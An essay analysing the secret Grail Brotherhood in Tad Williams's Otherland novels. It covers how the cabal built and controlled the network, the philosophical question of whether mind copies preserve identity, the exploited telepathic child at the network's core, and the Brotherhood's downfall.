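# The Grail Brotherhood in Tad Williams's Otherland: immortality bought with other people's minds

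## Who are the Grail Brotherhood, and how did they come to control Otherland?

*Otherland* is a science fiction novel by Tad Williams, which DAW Books brought out in four volumes between 1996 and 2001. *City of Golden Shadow* came first, followed by *River of Blue Fire* in 1998, *Mountain of Black Glass* a year later and finally *Sea of Silver Light*. The story takes place late in the twenty-first century, when a public virtual-reality network called the Net has replaced the internet. The Grail Brotherhood, a secret group of very rich and powerful people, has built a private network that is far more lifelike. Its makers call it the Grail network, and outsiders call it Otherland. Most of the members are old, and they plan to live in the network forever. SF Encyclopedia's *Williams, Tad* describes them as a cabal of "Secret Masters".

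Tandagore Syndrome is the illness that leaves children who use the Net in comas. Each member of the Brotherhood hopes to gain an undying virtual self through a procedure called the Grail process. At the Ceremony, the members plan to give up their bodies and begin life in the network. The Other is the mind that serves as Otherland's operating system, though most characters at first think it is an artificial intelligence. A citizen is a living human who uses a virtual body, or "sim", in a simulation. A puppet is a simulated character that the network runs and that supposedly has no mind. A copy is a virtual mind with a particular person's memories and character. Characters argue over whether puppets have moral status, meaning that their interests count for their own sake.

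### Where the idea came from

Williams had made his name with epic fantasy, above all the *Memory, Sorrow and Thorn* books. In SFFWorld's 1998 *Interview with Tad Williams*, he recalled that he first thought of thousands of invented worlds, "computer-created playgrounds for rich and powerful people", and laughed out loud when the idea came to him. It let him write science fiction and keep his castles and monsters. The rich owners were therefore in the plan from the beginning, but largely to explain who paid for worlds as different as a Rome of the Caesars and a Grimm fairy tale on the same river.

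Williams claimed a little expertise in the subject, having worked in multimedia at Apple Computer. Another *Interview with Tad Williams* on SFFWorld, from the time of the third volume, dates that work to the early 1980s and adds that his company later produced an interactive television show. According to Brown's *Profile* (1998), Williams told the magazine *SFX* that the river linking the simulated worlds came from listening to an interview with the writer of *A River Runs Through It*, which started him thinking about rivers as metaphors. He also told Brown that he was writing one 3,000-page novel in four parts and had to know the ending in advance, because the early chapters would be in print before he wrote the last ones. Much of the first volume's information about the Brotherhood therefore consists of guesses by its enemies.

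### The story as far as the break-in

Renie Sulaweyo teaches students to build and program virtual environments at a polytechnic in Durban, South Africa. She has brought up her young brother Stephen since their mother's death. He and his friends like to sneak into forbidden parts of the Net, including a club called Mister J's, and after one trip there he falls into a coma. Renie follows his trail into the club with her student !Xabbu, a San man from the Kalahari, and barely gets out. Afterwards she finds that someone has planted an image of a golden city on her computer.

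According to Publishers Weekly's *Otherland* (1996), she then loses her job, somebody firebombs her home, and a professor who was helping her with the image dies violently. The professor, Susan Van Bleeck, leaves her three names, including that of Murat Sagar Singh, a retired programmer who worked on Otherland's security and knows that the city is inside it.

Renie and !Xabbu take over a mothballed military base in the Drakensberg mountains, where they find equipment for long stays online. They break into Otherland with Singh and a blind French researcher, Martine Desroubins. The security system kills Singh. The others reach the golden city, Temilún, and meet more people who have been searching for it, including Orlando Gardiner, a dying teenager famous for his exploits in an online game, and his friend Sam Fredericks. An old man, Sellars, has scattered images of the city across the Net to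 recruit them. Before Sellars can finish explaining, assassins kill their host, Bolivar Atasco, at his home in the real world, and the group flees down the river.

By then they know they cannot log off. When someone outside tries to disconnect them, they suffer terrible pain, and anyone who dies in the network also dies in real life.

### What each member brings

Felix Jongleur, the head of the Brotherhood, was a child during the First World War and is now the oldest man alive. His body survives in a life-support tank at the top of a mile-high tower in Louisiana, the headquarters of his company, J Corp. According to Tropedia, a fan wiki, much of his fortune comes from Uncle Jingle, the host of a children's show, and related merchandise. The tower also holds his half of the machinery that runs Otherland.

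Robert Wells, who is over a hundred and heads the telecommunications giant Telemorphix, supplies most of the technology. General Daniel Yacoubian of the US Army provides military resources "under the table", in the words of TV Tropes, another fan wiki. Jiun Bhao, a Chinese businessman, is a major financial backer and second in influence only to Jongleur. Ricardo Klement, a South American drug lord, also brings money, which the others accept although they despise him for how he makes it.

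The Brotherhood meets in a simulation of ancient Egypt, where Jongleur presides as Osiris, lord of the dead, and makes the other members appear as gods too. Der Hörverlag's cast list for the German radio play of 2004–2005 identifies Wells as Ptah, Yacoubian as Horus and Jiun Bhao as Thoth. Klement is Khepri, the dung beetle, which is a deliberate insult according to TV Tropes.

No member could have built the network alone, and the partners do not trust one another. Kirkus Reviews (1996) noticed the factions in the first volume. Wells and Yacoubian scheme to remove Jongleur, while Jiun Bhao uses Jongleur's apparent weakness to bargain for a privileged place. Ymona Dedoblanco, who runs an electronics company that rivals Wells's, has taken part in the project for years but still needs Jongleur to explain it to her. Williams no doubt wrote the scene this way so that he could explain the project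 to the reader, but her ignorance also suggests that some members have paid enormous sums for something they cannot inspect, and that power within the group lies with the two men who own the machines.

### How the Brotherhood wins control and keeps it

The Grail Brotherhood gained control of Otherland first through money. According to Penguin Random House's description of the first volume, the best minds of two generations worked on the network. It runs on hardware that belongs to Jongleur and Wells, so no third party stands between the owners and anyone who enters. On the public Net, a puppet must identify itself as one if a citizen asks. Tropedia contrasts this rule with Otherland, whose inhabitants do not know that they live in a simulation and so could not answer correctly. Building a separate network also put the members beyond the reach of whatever authority governs the public Net.

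Governments could also obstruct the Brotherhood, which deals with them by having people inside. Tropedia jokes that half of the members are heads of state and the other half own heads of state. None of the leading members described above is a head of state, but the second half of the joke is closer to the plot. Yacoubian can divert an army's resources without any public decision, and an ordinary official who opposes the Brotherhood has little protection. Renie's former boyfriend Del Ray Chiume, who works for the United Nations, suffers badly for helping her.

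The Brotherhood also kills the people who know how Otherland's security works. Singh belonged to the team that designed it, and by the time Renie finds him, all his colleagues have died one after another in unusual circumstances. When the system kills him during the break-in, his body shows only signs of a heart attack, so the police have nothing to investigate.

Most of the people around the network never need to be threatened, though, let alone killed. Members own many of the simulated worlds and lease others for very large sums. Hideki Kunohara, a wealthy entomologist outside the inner circle, runs a world in which researchers pay to study insects at the insects' own scale. TV Tropes attributes his long neutrality to the fact that he could lose what he has by helping the intruders. He has killed nobody, but his silence helps protect Jongleur.

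Atasco, an archaeologist and former member of the Brotherhood, had a similar bargain and broke it. He oversaw the security project and received Temilún, where he could play out a history in which the peoples of ancient America became a world power. Fantasy Literature's *City of Golden Shadow by Tad Williams* describes its makers as researchers who want to see how events might have gone if certain factors had been different. The Brotherhood let Atasco keep this world after he withdrew. He then began working with Sellars against his old partners and offered Temilún as the meeting place for Sellars's recruits. Jongleur's hired killer, Dread, led the attack on the Atascos' island home in Colombia that killed Atasco and his wife.

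The owners, and to a lesser extent their tenants, benefit from harm to people who never agreed to anything. Publishers Weekly's *Mountain of Black Glass* says that in the third volume the network will give its rich owners "cyber-immortality", at least partly by taking something essential from the minds of children. The fourth volume complicates the cause of the comas, but the same people are harmed. *Ideal Spaces Virtual Realities in Cyberpunk Fiction* (2018), an article on the science fiction site Tor.com, makes the point by way of Neal Stephenson's *Snow Crash*, an earlier novel about the ownership of virtual reality, and adds that in Williams's version corporations have outgrown governments and hand out lives instead of money.

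### The unequal Net

The public network also has stark class divisions, as Pratt noted in *Future Shock*, an August 1999 profile of Williams for the weekly *Metro Santa Cruz*. Only the wealthy can afford attractive virtual bodies with a full range of features, and everybody pays by the second to walk through the better districts. Pratt thought this future looked a lot like the online world of his own day.

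Equipment also divides people. The most basic kinds are flat screens and goggles with hand controls. Better equipment includes harnesses and tanks of gel that press on the whole body, and the rich have a neurocannula, a socket in the neck that connects the brain directly to the network. Renie teaches people to build virtual worlds for a living, yet she has to occupy an abandoned army base to stay online as long as a rich person can at home.

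The prices are public and presumably legal, and they reflect divisions in the wider society, so none of this requires a conspiracy. Publishers Weekly noted that in the novel's South Africa, black citizens run the government while whites still hold most of the economic power. Renie grew up under that arrangement long before she heard of the Brotherhood.

### Is this a good account of elite capture?

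Social scientists call it elite capture when a small, powerful group takes a resource or institution that ought to serve many and turns it to its own use. *Otherland* can plausibly be read in these terms. In a 2012 interview with *Lightspeed*, Williams said that American reviewers had treated the books rather like *Star Trek* novels, while German critics used them to discuss what the twenty-first century would be like economically.

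Otherland itself fits the definition of capture badly, because it was never intended for the public, and building a private world doesn't capture anything. Outside Otherland, though, the Brotherhood takes over part of an army and the loyalty of officials, and it uses the Net to reach the children who play there. The clearest case is Mister J's, which Jongleur's employees run on the public network and design to draw in children, for the benefit of a private network those children will never be allowed to use.

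The novel portrays the mechanics of such a coalition rather well. People with technology, soldiers and cash each have something the others can't easily buy, and they cooperate without liking each other. The portrayal of the tenants is even better. Kunohara's neutrality is a more believable support for a bad system than assassins are, because it requires so little of him.

The secrecy is harder to accept. A project that employs two generations of gifted people leaves many who know something about it, and the Brotherhood keeps making enemies by trying to silence them. Singh learns what he helped to build from the deaths of his colleagues. The attack on Van Bleeck does not stop her from passing on the names that lead Renie to Otherland. The killings are also hard to reconcile with the claim that the Brotherhood already owns the world's governments, since people beyond the reach of any court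 or parliament would have less reason to arrange heart attacks. Their hold on the state is probably incomplete, and Williams probably also wanted a thriller.

While Williams was writing the fourth volume, SFFWorld asked him in *Interview with Tad Williams* whether a group like the Brotherhood would ever emerge. He answered, "Only if someone needed some cool bad guys for a story." The interview consists of quick questions and jokes, so his answer is weak evidence of his political views. A few lines earlier, he had compared the power to bend reality to one's will with ordinary wealth and joked that "you can get almost the same effect with money", which would not require a secret society.

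The Net's inequality is enough to show how the poor are excluded. Price alone keeps Renie out of the good districts, without anyone having to lie to her or burn down her home. But unequal access only leaves her with less than richer people have. The Brotherhood adds a second kind of harm by taking what people already have, as it does when Stephen is left in a coma for the sake of a project his family does not even suspect exists.

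It is less clear whether the second harm needs a conspiracy. Suppose that Jongleur sold places in Otherland openly, as a very expensive medical service, and that some children on the public Net fell ill as a result. The cases would be scattered over many countries, with no obvious common cause, and the families would face companies at least as strong as their governments. Proof might take years. Customers and tenants like Kunohara would have strong motives to doubt the evidence. But parents would know whom to accuse, and few scandals could hurt a company more than one over comatose children. Secrecy gives the Brotherhood time that open dealing might not. It is useful to the owners, but their power comes from the machines and the money.

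Williams later made similar comments in *Interview with Tad Williams*, which SFFWorld republished from the German site Gamesdynamite in the mid-2000s. Asked whether his fiction was coming true, he mentioned articles about rich men who were openly paying for research into longer life. He was more worried that American politicians were sending out prepared news items without labelling them as government material and considered this perfectly reasonable, and that hardly anyone outside the left seemed to mind.

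## Would the Grail process have let its buyers live for ever?

In the project that Jongleur has to explain to Dedoblanco, each member has paid for a copy of themselves. According to the booklet that Der Hörverlag issued with the radio play, Jongleur and his helpers will make a data copy of every member that can go on living in the network. At the Ceremony, the members will bring these copies to life and kill their own bodies. On this account, the copy is made beforehand and nobody moves from the brain into the machine, so each member has to trust that he or she will be the one who wakes up. The radio play shortens the novels a good deal, so some of these details may not be in the books.

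The reason the body has to die is less obvious, because copying doesn't seem to hurt the person copied. Jongleur's two henchmen, Finney and Mudd, lie in sarcophagi in his tower while copies of them hunt Paul Jonas, an amnesiac Englishman, through the simulated worlds. Dread makes thousands of copies of himself, according to Tropedia, and carries on as before. The members probably have to die less for technical reasons than because survivors could complain. An old man who lived through the process would wake in the same failing body, having spent a fortune on eternal life that somebody else was enjoying under his name.

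Some copies also turn out badly. In the second volume, Jonas reaches a simulated Venice and meets Eleanora. Her lover, a gang boss who belonged to the Brotherhood, died before he could enter the network and exists there only as a faulty copy. Tropedia describes Azador, a "gypsy" adventurer who appears in several worlds, as another imperfect copy. TV Tropes traces his character to Jongleur's childhood fantasy of being a carefree gypsy.

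Even a perfect copy would last only as long as somebody kept the machines running. Jongleur also worries privately that members who insist on treating the simulations as fake may find eternity tiresome.

### What happens at the Ceremony

The Brotherhood sets the date for its plan in the third volume, according to Penguin Random House's description. The plan has already failed when the fourth volume, *Sea of Silver Light*, opens, according to the publisher's description at the bookseller Powell's and Fantasy Literature's review.

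The members gather in Jongleur's simulated Egypt. Ricardo Klement, the drug lord, is the first to attempt the process, and he emerges with what looks like brain damage. All the others who go through with it die. Dread is attacking the Other at that moment, and the whole network goes out of control. Jongleur, Wells and Yacoubian survive because they only pretended to take part.

Renie's companions watch from the top of a black mountain, where the Other has opened a window into Egypt. Orlando, who is dying of the rapid-ageing disease progeria, steps through the window and attacks General Yacoubian. His friends follow, and one of them, a teenager who calls himself T4b, kills him. Yacoubian had kept his body out of the Ceremony, but it dies too, because anyone who dies in the network also dies outside it.

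The sources disagree about Jiun Bhao's death. Der Hörverlag names only three members who held back from the process, which would put him among the dead along with Dedoblanco. According to TV Tropes, he dies shortly after Dread takes over the system, despite the privileged position he had negotiated with Jongleur. That position may have allowed him to wait before undergoing the process.

Klement's fate is also unclear. The booklet calls him the only member to survive the crossing, but TV Tropes reports that Nemesis, a search program, ends up inhabiting his copy. The radio play's cast list has the same actor playing Klement and Nemesis, so the dull-witted man the others take for a damaged Klement is probably the program. In that case, none of the buyers survived the crossing.

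The leaders' caution makes sense as a guard against faulty machinery. If Klement had woken up healthy and cheerful, they would have learned that the copying worked, but not whether Klement himself was alive. A good copy would remember his childhood, answer to his name and report that the crossing had gone well, even if the original had died.

### The daughter and the tutor

Before Jongleur put his hopes in the network, he tried to make another person into himself. He had a female clone of himself made, Avialle, and raised her as his daughter. She was to bear a male clone of Jongleur, who would grow up as Jongleur had and become what Tropedia calls a "perfect copy".

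The upbringing had to match Jongleur's own. His mother had been in love with her tutor, so he hired Jonas to teach Avialle and intended her to fall in love with him. He chose Jonas because Jonas had attended the school where other boys had bullied Jongleur, and he planned to have Jonas murdered when the job was done. Jongleur also considered cloning his mother, but could not bring himself to disturb her grave.

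Avialle and Jonas fell in love. Finney and Mudd, who were supervising the project, discovered them, and in the struggle that followed Avialle fell from a tower window and died. Jongleur punished Jonas by wiping his memory and putting him into a simulation of the First World War trenches, where he spent years.

The plan could not have made Jongleur immortal. The boy would have shared his genes and perhaps his temper, but he would have had a different body and no memory of Jongleur's life. At best he would have remembered similar things happening to himself. Identical twins raised in the same house are more alike than that, and nobody thinks that one twin survives in the other. The Grail process is a harder case because it at least copies the memories.

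### Copied at noon, dead at one

Suppose the machines copy Dedoblanco's mind at noon. She has lunch, quarrels with Wells and changes her will. At one o'clock her body dies and the copy wakes up, remembering nothing after noon. Has she survived?

Some philosophers think that a person is a living human body, or at least cannot outlast one. If they are right, Dedoblanco dies at one o'clock, and the copy is somebody new who wrongly believes that she was once a child. It makes no difference whether the gap lasts an hour or a tenth of a second, or how good the copy is. On this view, every member who went through with the Ceremony committed suicide, and would have done so even if Dread had not interfered.

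Others think that a person continues wherever her memories, intentions and character continue. On this view, the copy looks like a Dedoblanco who has lost an hour, and people survive losing an hour to drugs or concussion. But the woman at lunch also continues the Dedoblanco of noon, and in the ordinary way. If both were identical with the woman at noon, they would have to be identical with each other. Only one of them knows about the new will, though, so they can't both be Dedoblanco.

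The usual repair is to add that the continuity must not branch, but whether Dedoblanco survives then depends on what counts as a branch. If any fork is fatal, she stopped existing at noon, even though the woman at lunch noticed nothing. If only minds that are awake count as branches, she survives provided that the technicians leave the copy asleep until one. She doesn't survive if they switch it on at half past twelve. It is hard to believe that her life depends on a switch in another building. Still, the Brotherhood's plan to kill the bodies as the copies wake would fit the more lenient rule fairly well.

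Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, discussed a very similar case in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A scanner on Earth records every cell of his body, and a machine on Mars builds a replica from the record. The scanner also damages his heart, leaving him a few days to live while the replica is already alive and well. Parfit argued that once we know everything about the two bodies and the two minds, there is no further fact about which of them is really him. He thought we should care instead about Relation R, which consists of direct psychological links, such as remembering yesterday, and overlapping chains of such links, whatever causes them. The man on Earth has this relation to his replica almost in full, so Parfit concluded that his position is about as good as ordinary survival.

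By this standard Dedoblanco gets most of what she paid for. She loses her memories of lunch and the quarrel, and her reasons for changing the will. The loss grows with the interval between the copy and the Ceremony, so if the copy were made five years before, she would lose five years. I find this the most convincing treatment of the missing hour because it doesn't require anything decisive to happen at noon or at one.

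Parfit's view would be an odd one for the Brotherhood to adopt, though. He wrote that giving up the belief in a deep further fact about personal identity made him less concerned about the rest of his own life and more concerned about other people. A member persuaded by him could enter the network with less worry, but would have much less reason to harm anyone to get there.

### Would a slower method have been safer?

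Many people who distrust copying prefer gradual replacement, in which tiny devices take over from the neurons of a living brain a few at a time. The patient stays awake and at no point seems to die. Wiley and Koene (2016), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading over Scan-and-Copy*, argued that this preference has no good basis. They assumed that both methods work perfectly and produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom. They then linked the two methods through an imaginary procedure that replaces every neuron at once.

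Copying and instant replacement both move the work of neurons across a distance. In scan-and-copy the new brain may be across the room, while in replacement each device sits beside its neuron, some 10 to 100 microns away from centre to centre. Added up over billions of neurons, these small moves come to hundreds or even thousands of kilometres. Wiley and Koene saw no reason why a person should survive a move of microns and die of a move of metres. Anyone who thinks there is a limit has to say where it lies. If survival fades with distance, then identical brains contain different proportions of the original person depending on where the surgeons put them.

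Gradual replacement can be sped up by degrees until it is instant. Replacing the brain's neurons over 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 every second, and doing it in one day would mean replacing about a million every second. Here too, any line between a safe speed and a fatal one looks arbitrary. In reply to the suggestion that slow replacement preserves a stream of consciousness, Wiley and Koene asked what theory would make the stream depend on speed when the resulting brain is the same. They concluded that either both methods preserve the person or neither does. They prefer to think that both do, but their argument doesn't establish this, and someone certain that copying kills could use it to reject gradual replacement as well.

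I think the weak point is the assumption that identical products must have identical status. An object's identity often depends on its history. If I lend you a coin and you give me back another just like it, it isn't the coin I lent you, even though no examination of it will reveal the switch. Similarly, a defender of gradual replacement can say that each new device joins a working brain and helps to keep it working, whereas the scanned brain stops and a different one starts. That is a physical difference between the procedures, even if it leaves no trace in the result. Perhaps it shouldn't matter to the patient, and Parfit would say that it shouldn't, but Wiley and Koene's appeal to simplicity doesn't show this.

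Their argument also covers only methods that destroy the original brain, with no overlap between the two minds. It therefore doesn't apply if Dedoblanco is copied at noon and has lunch before he is killed at one o'clock. When the original goes on living, they recommend saying that one person has split into two, each with an equal claim to their shared past. This reasonably describes the noon copy, but it makes the Ceremony look worse, because the man who is killed has as good a claim to be Dedoblanco as the copy has.

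### Jonas, Orlando and Sellars

Jonas spends most of the story trying to get home. According to the synopsis on Onleihe (2022), a German library lending platform, he has recovered much of his memory by the second volume, except for the last few years. He remembers working in a museum and leading an unremarkable life. Nandi Paradivasch, an opponent of the Brotherhood, tells him that he is a prisoner in a simulation, which is true but incomplete. When Jonas confronts Jongleur in the fourth volume, he still doesn't know that he is a copy, though Jongleur does. He learns this only near the end.

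Tropedia contrasts the uploaded Jonas with "the real Jonas" and notes that his relationship with Martine has to start again because he is an upload. This suggests that the original is still alive and remembers none of the upload's travels. If a person is a body, the traveller was never Paul Jonas, and the man who loved Avialle has been somewhere else all along. If psychological continuity is enough, both have a claim to be Jonas, and the problem of the woman at lunch returns, this time lasting for years. Jonas has been hoping to wake up in his own body and walk out, and discovering that he is a copy takes that away whatever he believes about identity. So it seems too quick to say, as Parfit would, that he has lost nothing that matters by being a copy.

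The copy of Jonas despairs, then throws himself in Dread's way to give the others time, and dies. His death is a real sacrifice even though another Jonas survives, because he loses memories and friendships that the other man lacks.

Orlando dies during the fight at the Ceremony, and the Other, which seems to regard him as a hero, brings him back as a copy. The copy climbs out of a well at the centre of the network and defeats the copies of Finney and Mudd. Sellars starts an upload program just before his body gives out under the strain of the final struggle. He and his copy overlap little or not at all, so his case comes closest to the clean transfer that the Brotherhood wanted. TV Tropes still says that "he (or rather a copy)" goes on.

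Orlando and Sellars later watch their own funerals. If a person is a body, the mourners are right that Orlando and Sellars have died, and the two spectators are mistaken about who they are. On the psychological view, the mourners are burying remains that Orlando and Sellars no longer need. Parfit's approach allows for both reactions, because a body that people loved is gone but most of what they valued in its owner survives. Williams seems comfortable with both, since he called his later story about Orlando "The Happiest Dead Boy in the World".

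### Does Williams favour his heroes?

The Brotherhood's members die because Dread attacks the network at the wrong moment, so their deaths don't show whether a copy can be the same person as its original. Tropedia calls it ironic that the uploads of Orlando and Sellars succeed where the Brotherhood's fail, which could suggest that copying counts as survival for good people and as death for bad ones. But Jonas is a hero too, and finding out that he is a copy nearly destroys him, while the copies of the villains Finney and Mudd work well.

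Orlando wants more time as badly as Jongleur does, and has had far less of it, and Sellars uploads himself on purpose. They differ from the Brotherhood in what they were prepared to do to other people, not in wanting to live, and Williams rewards them for that difference. This poetic justice also lets him avoid an awkward case. If Dread had waited a day, Jongleur's copy might have woken in Egypt young, healthy and with all his memories. Anyone glad that Orlando survived would then have had to admit that Jongleur had survived too.

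The heroes' new life isn't entirely innocent either. Orlando and Sellars did not build or pay for the network, but they can exist only because the Brotherhood did both. After the Other dies, they go on living in a copy of the Brotherhood's network.

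## Whose minds does the network use, and how did its owners lose it?

The Other, who runs Otherland and makes its copies of people, is a human being. The first volume hides this well. Renie and her friends meet him during the break-in and take him for the security system, according to the novel's own recap on Onleihe. By the second volume he looks like an operating system that has somehow become sentient. Science fiction readers already knew stories about computers that grow complex enough to become conscious, and Williams lets them believe this is another one for most of the four books.

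### Olga Pirofsky's son

Olga Pirofsky, a widow in Canada, plays the clown Uncle Jingle in Jongleur's online children's show. In the second volume she begins to have terrible headaches. She suspects her work is the cause, and comes across Tandagore Syndrome while investigating. Later she hears children's voices in her head and follows them to Louisiana. Sellars and a lawyer, Catur Ramsey, help her get into Jongleur's tower with the cleaning staff. She taps the data lines for Sellars and continues up to the private rooms, where she learns that the baby she lost some thirty years earlier did not die.

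According to TV Tropes, somebody took the boy from his mother at birth, when his first burst of telepathy killed several of the doctors and nurses. Only his brain is left, and the Brotherhood keeps it deep-frozen in a satellite in geosynchronous orbit because his mind can still kill anyone it touches. A frozen brain could not think, so Williams presumably means that it is kept below body temperature but above freezing. People who meet the Other online feel a paralysing cold, which Tropedia attributes to the cold of his prison.

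According to Tropedia, the Brotherhood also harvested the brains of foetuses and put them in the satellite with his to give the system more capacity.

### What he does for the network

It isn't clear why so many computers need him. Most of the hardware is on Earth, and a signal takes about a quarter of a second to reach a satellite at that height and come back. A contributor to TV Tropes' *Headscratchers*, where fans discuss plot holes, put the delay at half a second or more and pointed out that the characters notice none until the Other dies. The same contributor wondered whether the Other supervises the system and leaves the calculating to the machines. That would fit what happens after his death, when, according to Tropedia, Otherland loses its depth but survives as the largest and most sophisticated simulation in the world.

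The Other probably adds the realism. Visitors smell things that their equipment cannot produce, because he acts directly on their minds. The same power traps them online and makes deaths in the network fatal. Nobody designed these effects, and the realism the members were paying for comes from the same power that killed Singh.

The Other also builds the copies. Each member has a neural implant that duplicates their brainwaves, and from these the Other assembles a layered copy that includes the member's personality. Orlando never had such an implant, yet the Other copied him, which led the same fan to suspect that the implants are unnecessary and that the Other makes the copies by telepathy alone. If so, the members' eternal life depended on their prisoner's goodwill.

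### The boy in the well

Tropedia refers to the Brotherhood's decades of torture and manipulation of the Other. The best picture of what this was like for him comes from a world he made for himself at the centre of the network, without the members noticing. He filled it with figures from fairy tales and nursery rhymes, but also with monsters. The radio play calls some of them *Schnöre* and *Teks*, and Renie realises while running from them that they must be engineers and technicians. A child who kept hearing those words, and knew only that the people they referred to hurt him, might well imagine such monsters. According to TV Tropes, the copies of Finney and Mudd that appear throughout Otherland are also his work and personify his nightmares.

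Most of the kindness in his life came from Martine. At eight, she took part in an experiment on sensory perception and spent a long time in a dark room, where she got to know a mysterious child. She told him stories and sang to him, until a technical accident blinded her. Thirty years later, on top of the black mountain, she hears a giant in chains singing a song about an angel, and recognises it as one she taught that child.

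The song belongs to a fairy tale about a boy trapped in a well, and the Other believes he is the boy. He quietly arranges events in the network to follow the tale, in which heroes struggle against hopeless odds to set the boy free. This explains much that seems arbitrary in the earlier volumes, such as the woman with many names and faces who keeps telling the travellers to find a black mountain. She is an image of Jongleur's dead daughter Avialle, who had been the Other's friend, and the Other uses her to call the travellers to him.

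In the tale, the boy escapes by going to heaven. According to Tropedia, the Other may not understand that this means dying. Roz Kaveney, reviewing for Amazon.co.uk, called the fourth volume an enquiry into how people use storytelling to structure what they perceive. Most people can check their stories against a life outside them, but the Other has had only a few stories and a great deal of pain, and he fits everything he meets into the stories.

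### What happened to the children

In the first volume, Sellars tells his recruits that he has found a connection between the network and thousands of sick children, which he can neither explain nor deny. In a later statement, which Penguin Random House uses to advertise the third volume, he accuses the Brotherhood of having "manipulated and injured" the children's minds. Publishers Weekly described a theft from children's minds, which was a reasonable guess in 1999, before the last volume came out.

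In accounts of that volume, the Other is the one who harms the children. Der Hörverlag's booklet says he is fond of them, lures them into his network and keeps them there. According to TV Tropes, he tries to play with them and breaks them. Tropedia describes a scene in which a character guesses this too, that he wanted friends and played too rough, and is wrong. In Tropedia's account, he wanted to create friends, the inhabitants of his fairy-tale world, and was studying real children to learn how they work. This version is probably right, because Tropedia describes the novel as raising the other theory and correcting it. It also agrees with the booklet, since he could hardly study the children without keeping them there.

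The children do seem to wake. As the Other is dying, Sellars sends Christabel Sorensen, the young daughter of a security officer, and Cho-Cho, a homeless boy, to the bottom of the well to persuade him to let his captives go. The choice makes sense because by the second volume the Other lets only children past his defences. The plan works, according to the booklet. A reader on Goodreads complained in 2011 that the children "get better on their own, more or less", which he thought a poor reward for three thousand pages. His complaint is weak evidence that every child recovered, or recovered fully.

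If they did recover, this counts against the theory of theft. If the network had removed something essential from Stephen's mind, releasing him would not have restored it. A child whose mind was only studied, or even copied, could still recover fully. Tropedia reports that the novel raises the possibility that the children are conscious inside their motionless bodies, but later rejects it.

The 1999 reviewer was nevertheless close to the truth. The project runs on minds taken from children, but those children are Olga's son and the foetuses in the satellite, not the patients in the hospitals.

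### Mister J's and what the owners knew

Stephen falls ill after going back to Mister J's, where Renie has already rescued him once. Publishers Weekly compared the place to the Hellfire Club, an eighteenth-century society notorious for debauchery. When Renie and !Xabbu go there to investigate, a figure of the goddess Kali hypnotises them, and they escape only because Sellars intervenes. Stephen's friend Eddie has convulsions when Renie asks him what happened there.

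The radio play's cast list shows that two of the people in charge of the club, the fat Strimbello and an elegant companion, are Mudd and Finney under other names. The Other makes copies of these two men, so their presence doesn't prove that Jongleur knew everything that went on. But the club left some children in comas, and his employees kept it open.

Olga discovers that no child who took part in the Uncle Jingle show ever fell ill, which is harder to explain away and makes her suspect that her employer is involved. It could be chance, or the Other might have held back where his mother was working. More likely, J Corp protected the children it made money from, and to do that it would have needed a fair idea of where the danger lay. The booklet mentions that the Other told Avialle, who died years before Stephen's coma, about children whom the Grail project was swallowing up.

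If the network steals parts of children's minds by design, anyone who joined the Brotherhood knowing this is like a patient who orders a stolen kidney. According to Tropedia, the members did not need the comas and may never have learned what the Other wanted with the children, since he hid his private world from them. Jongleur would still be guilty of knowingly tolerating harm. He had good reason to think his network was hurting children, and he carried on because he might have died if he stopped.

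Some of the others knew much less. Dedoblanco, who could not follow the project without help, might truthfully say that nobody had told her about any children. But the Atascos did not know either, and they asked questions about the network and left the Brotherhood when nobody answered. A member who noticed why they had left and still preferred not to ask was at least reckless, because she knew there might be something terrible to find out and left other people to bear the risk.

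Everything the Brotherhood did to Olga's son was deliberate. It imprisoned and hurt him because the network needed him, and it added the foetuses when he was not enough. This makes it hard to shift the blame for the comas onto him. He is at least thirty, but he has never had the chance to grow up, and nobody would hold a small child responsible for accidents in a system he was forced to run.

### How Jongleur loses control

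The trouble starts well before anyone attacks the network. In the second volume the simulations suffer increasingly frequent "system spasms," and paying researchers in Kunohara's insect world find they can't log off. The Other also steals artificial creatures that Sellars bred from antivirus programs, and Sellars discovers Otherland while investigating the theft. When the Other sings Jongleur the song about the angel, Jongleur is rattled and orders Dread to find out where the song comes from.

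Dread was a bad choice because he can take over computer systems with a gift he calls his "twist", which Tropedia describes as telekinesis on the scale of single electrons. He had learned about Otherland during the attack on the Atascos, when he listened in on Sellars's briefing and told his assistant, Dulcinea Anwin, to disconnect one of the guests, an elderly Chinese woman named Quan Li. He and Anwin then took turns impersonating her. In the third volume, Renie's companions unmask him, and he kidnaps Martine to make her explain how the gateways between the worlds work.

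At the Ceremony, Dread fights the Other and wins. According to Fantasy Literature, he also gains access to the rest of the internet, including air traffic control and perhaps nuclear weapons. He spends much of his time turning Otherland's worlds into places to kill people. Wells, one of the few Brotherhood members still alive, joins him and interrogates his prisoners. When they escape, Dread kills Wells in a rage.

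Jongleur has to walk through the Other's fairy-tale country with !Xabbu and Sam, in the virtual body of a young man. Penguin Random House calls this an "uneasy alliance", and it ends when he no longer needs it. In the chaos around the well, he seizes a device that opens gateways and goes home. Publishers Weekly thought one of the book's two master villains, presumably Jongleur, might earn some grudging respect. He has stamina, but he has just left several people to die at the bottom of a network he built.

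By the time Jongleur wakes in his tank, Sellars and Olga have broken into his systems, and all he can do is send Finney and Mudd after her. Inside the network, the dying Other finally overpowers Dread. Anwin helps by flooding Dread's system with the recordings Dread made of the women he murdered. Dread ends up in a coma, dreaming that the women are hunting him.

In the chapter "Star Over Louisiana", the Other then crashes his satellite into the tower, whose missiles fail to stop it. Jongleur dies there after the Other has assaulted his mind. Der Hörverlag's booklet leaves out the crash, but both fan wikis describe it, and Tropedia adds that the Other got to feel his mother's love.

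### Was it bad luck?

One Goodreads reviewer objected in 2014 to "convenient or out of nowhere powers and coincidences", and Dread's twist, his ability to move electrons with his mind, is a good example. Nothing about the Grail project makes it likely that one of its hired killers would have such a power. The Other had failed to free himself in thirty years, despite his own enormous powers. Without Dread, Jongleur might have got through the Ceremony safely, so the whole disaster begins to look like a plot device.

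Dread's gift is a coincidence, but Jongleur is responsible for his position. Jongleur hired him for the gift, had him trained as an assassin, and led him to the network by sending him to murder a man who knew about it. People who settle disputes by murder need to keep a murderer close by, and that murderer will probably learn their secrets.

Jongleur's hold over the Other was also easy to take over because it depended on fear, which anyone able to frighten the Other could use. Once Dread could frighten and hurt the Other more than Jongleur could, Jongleur had no leverage left. The Other fought Dread for his own sake, but he had no reason to protect the man who had kept him in the cold.

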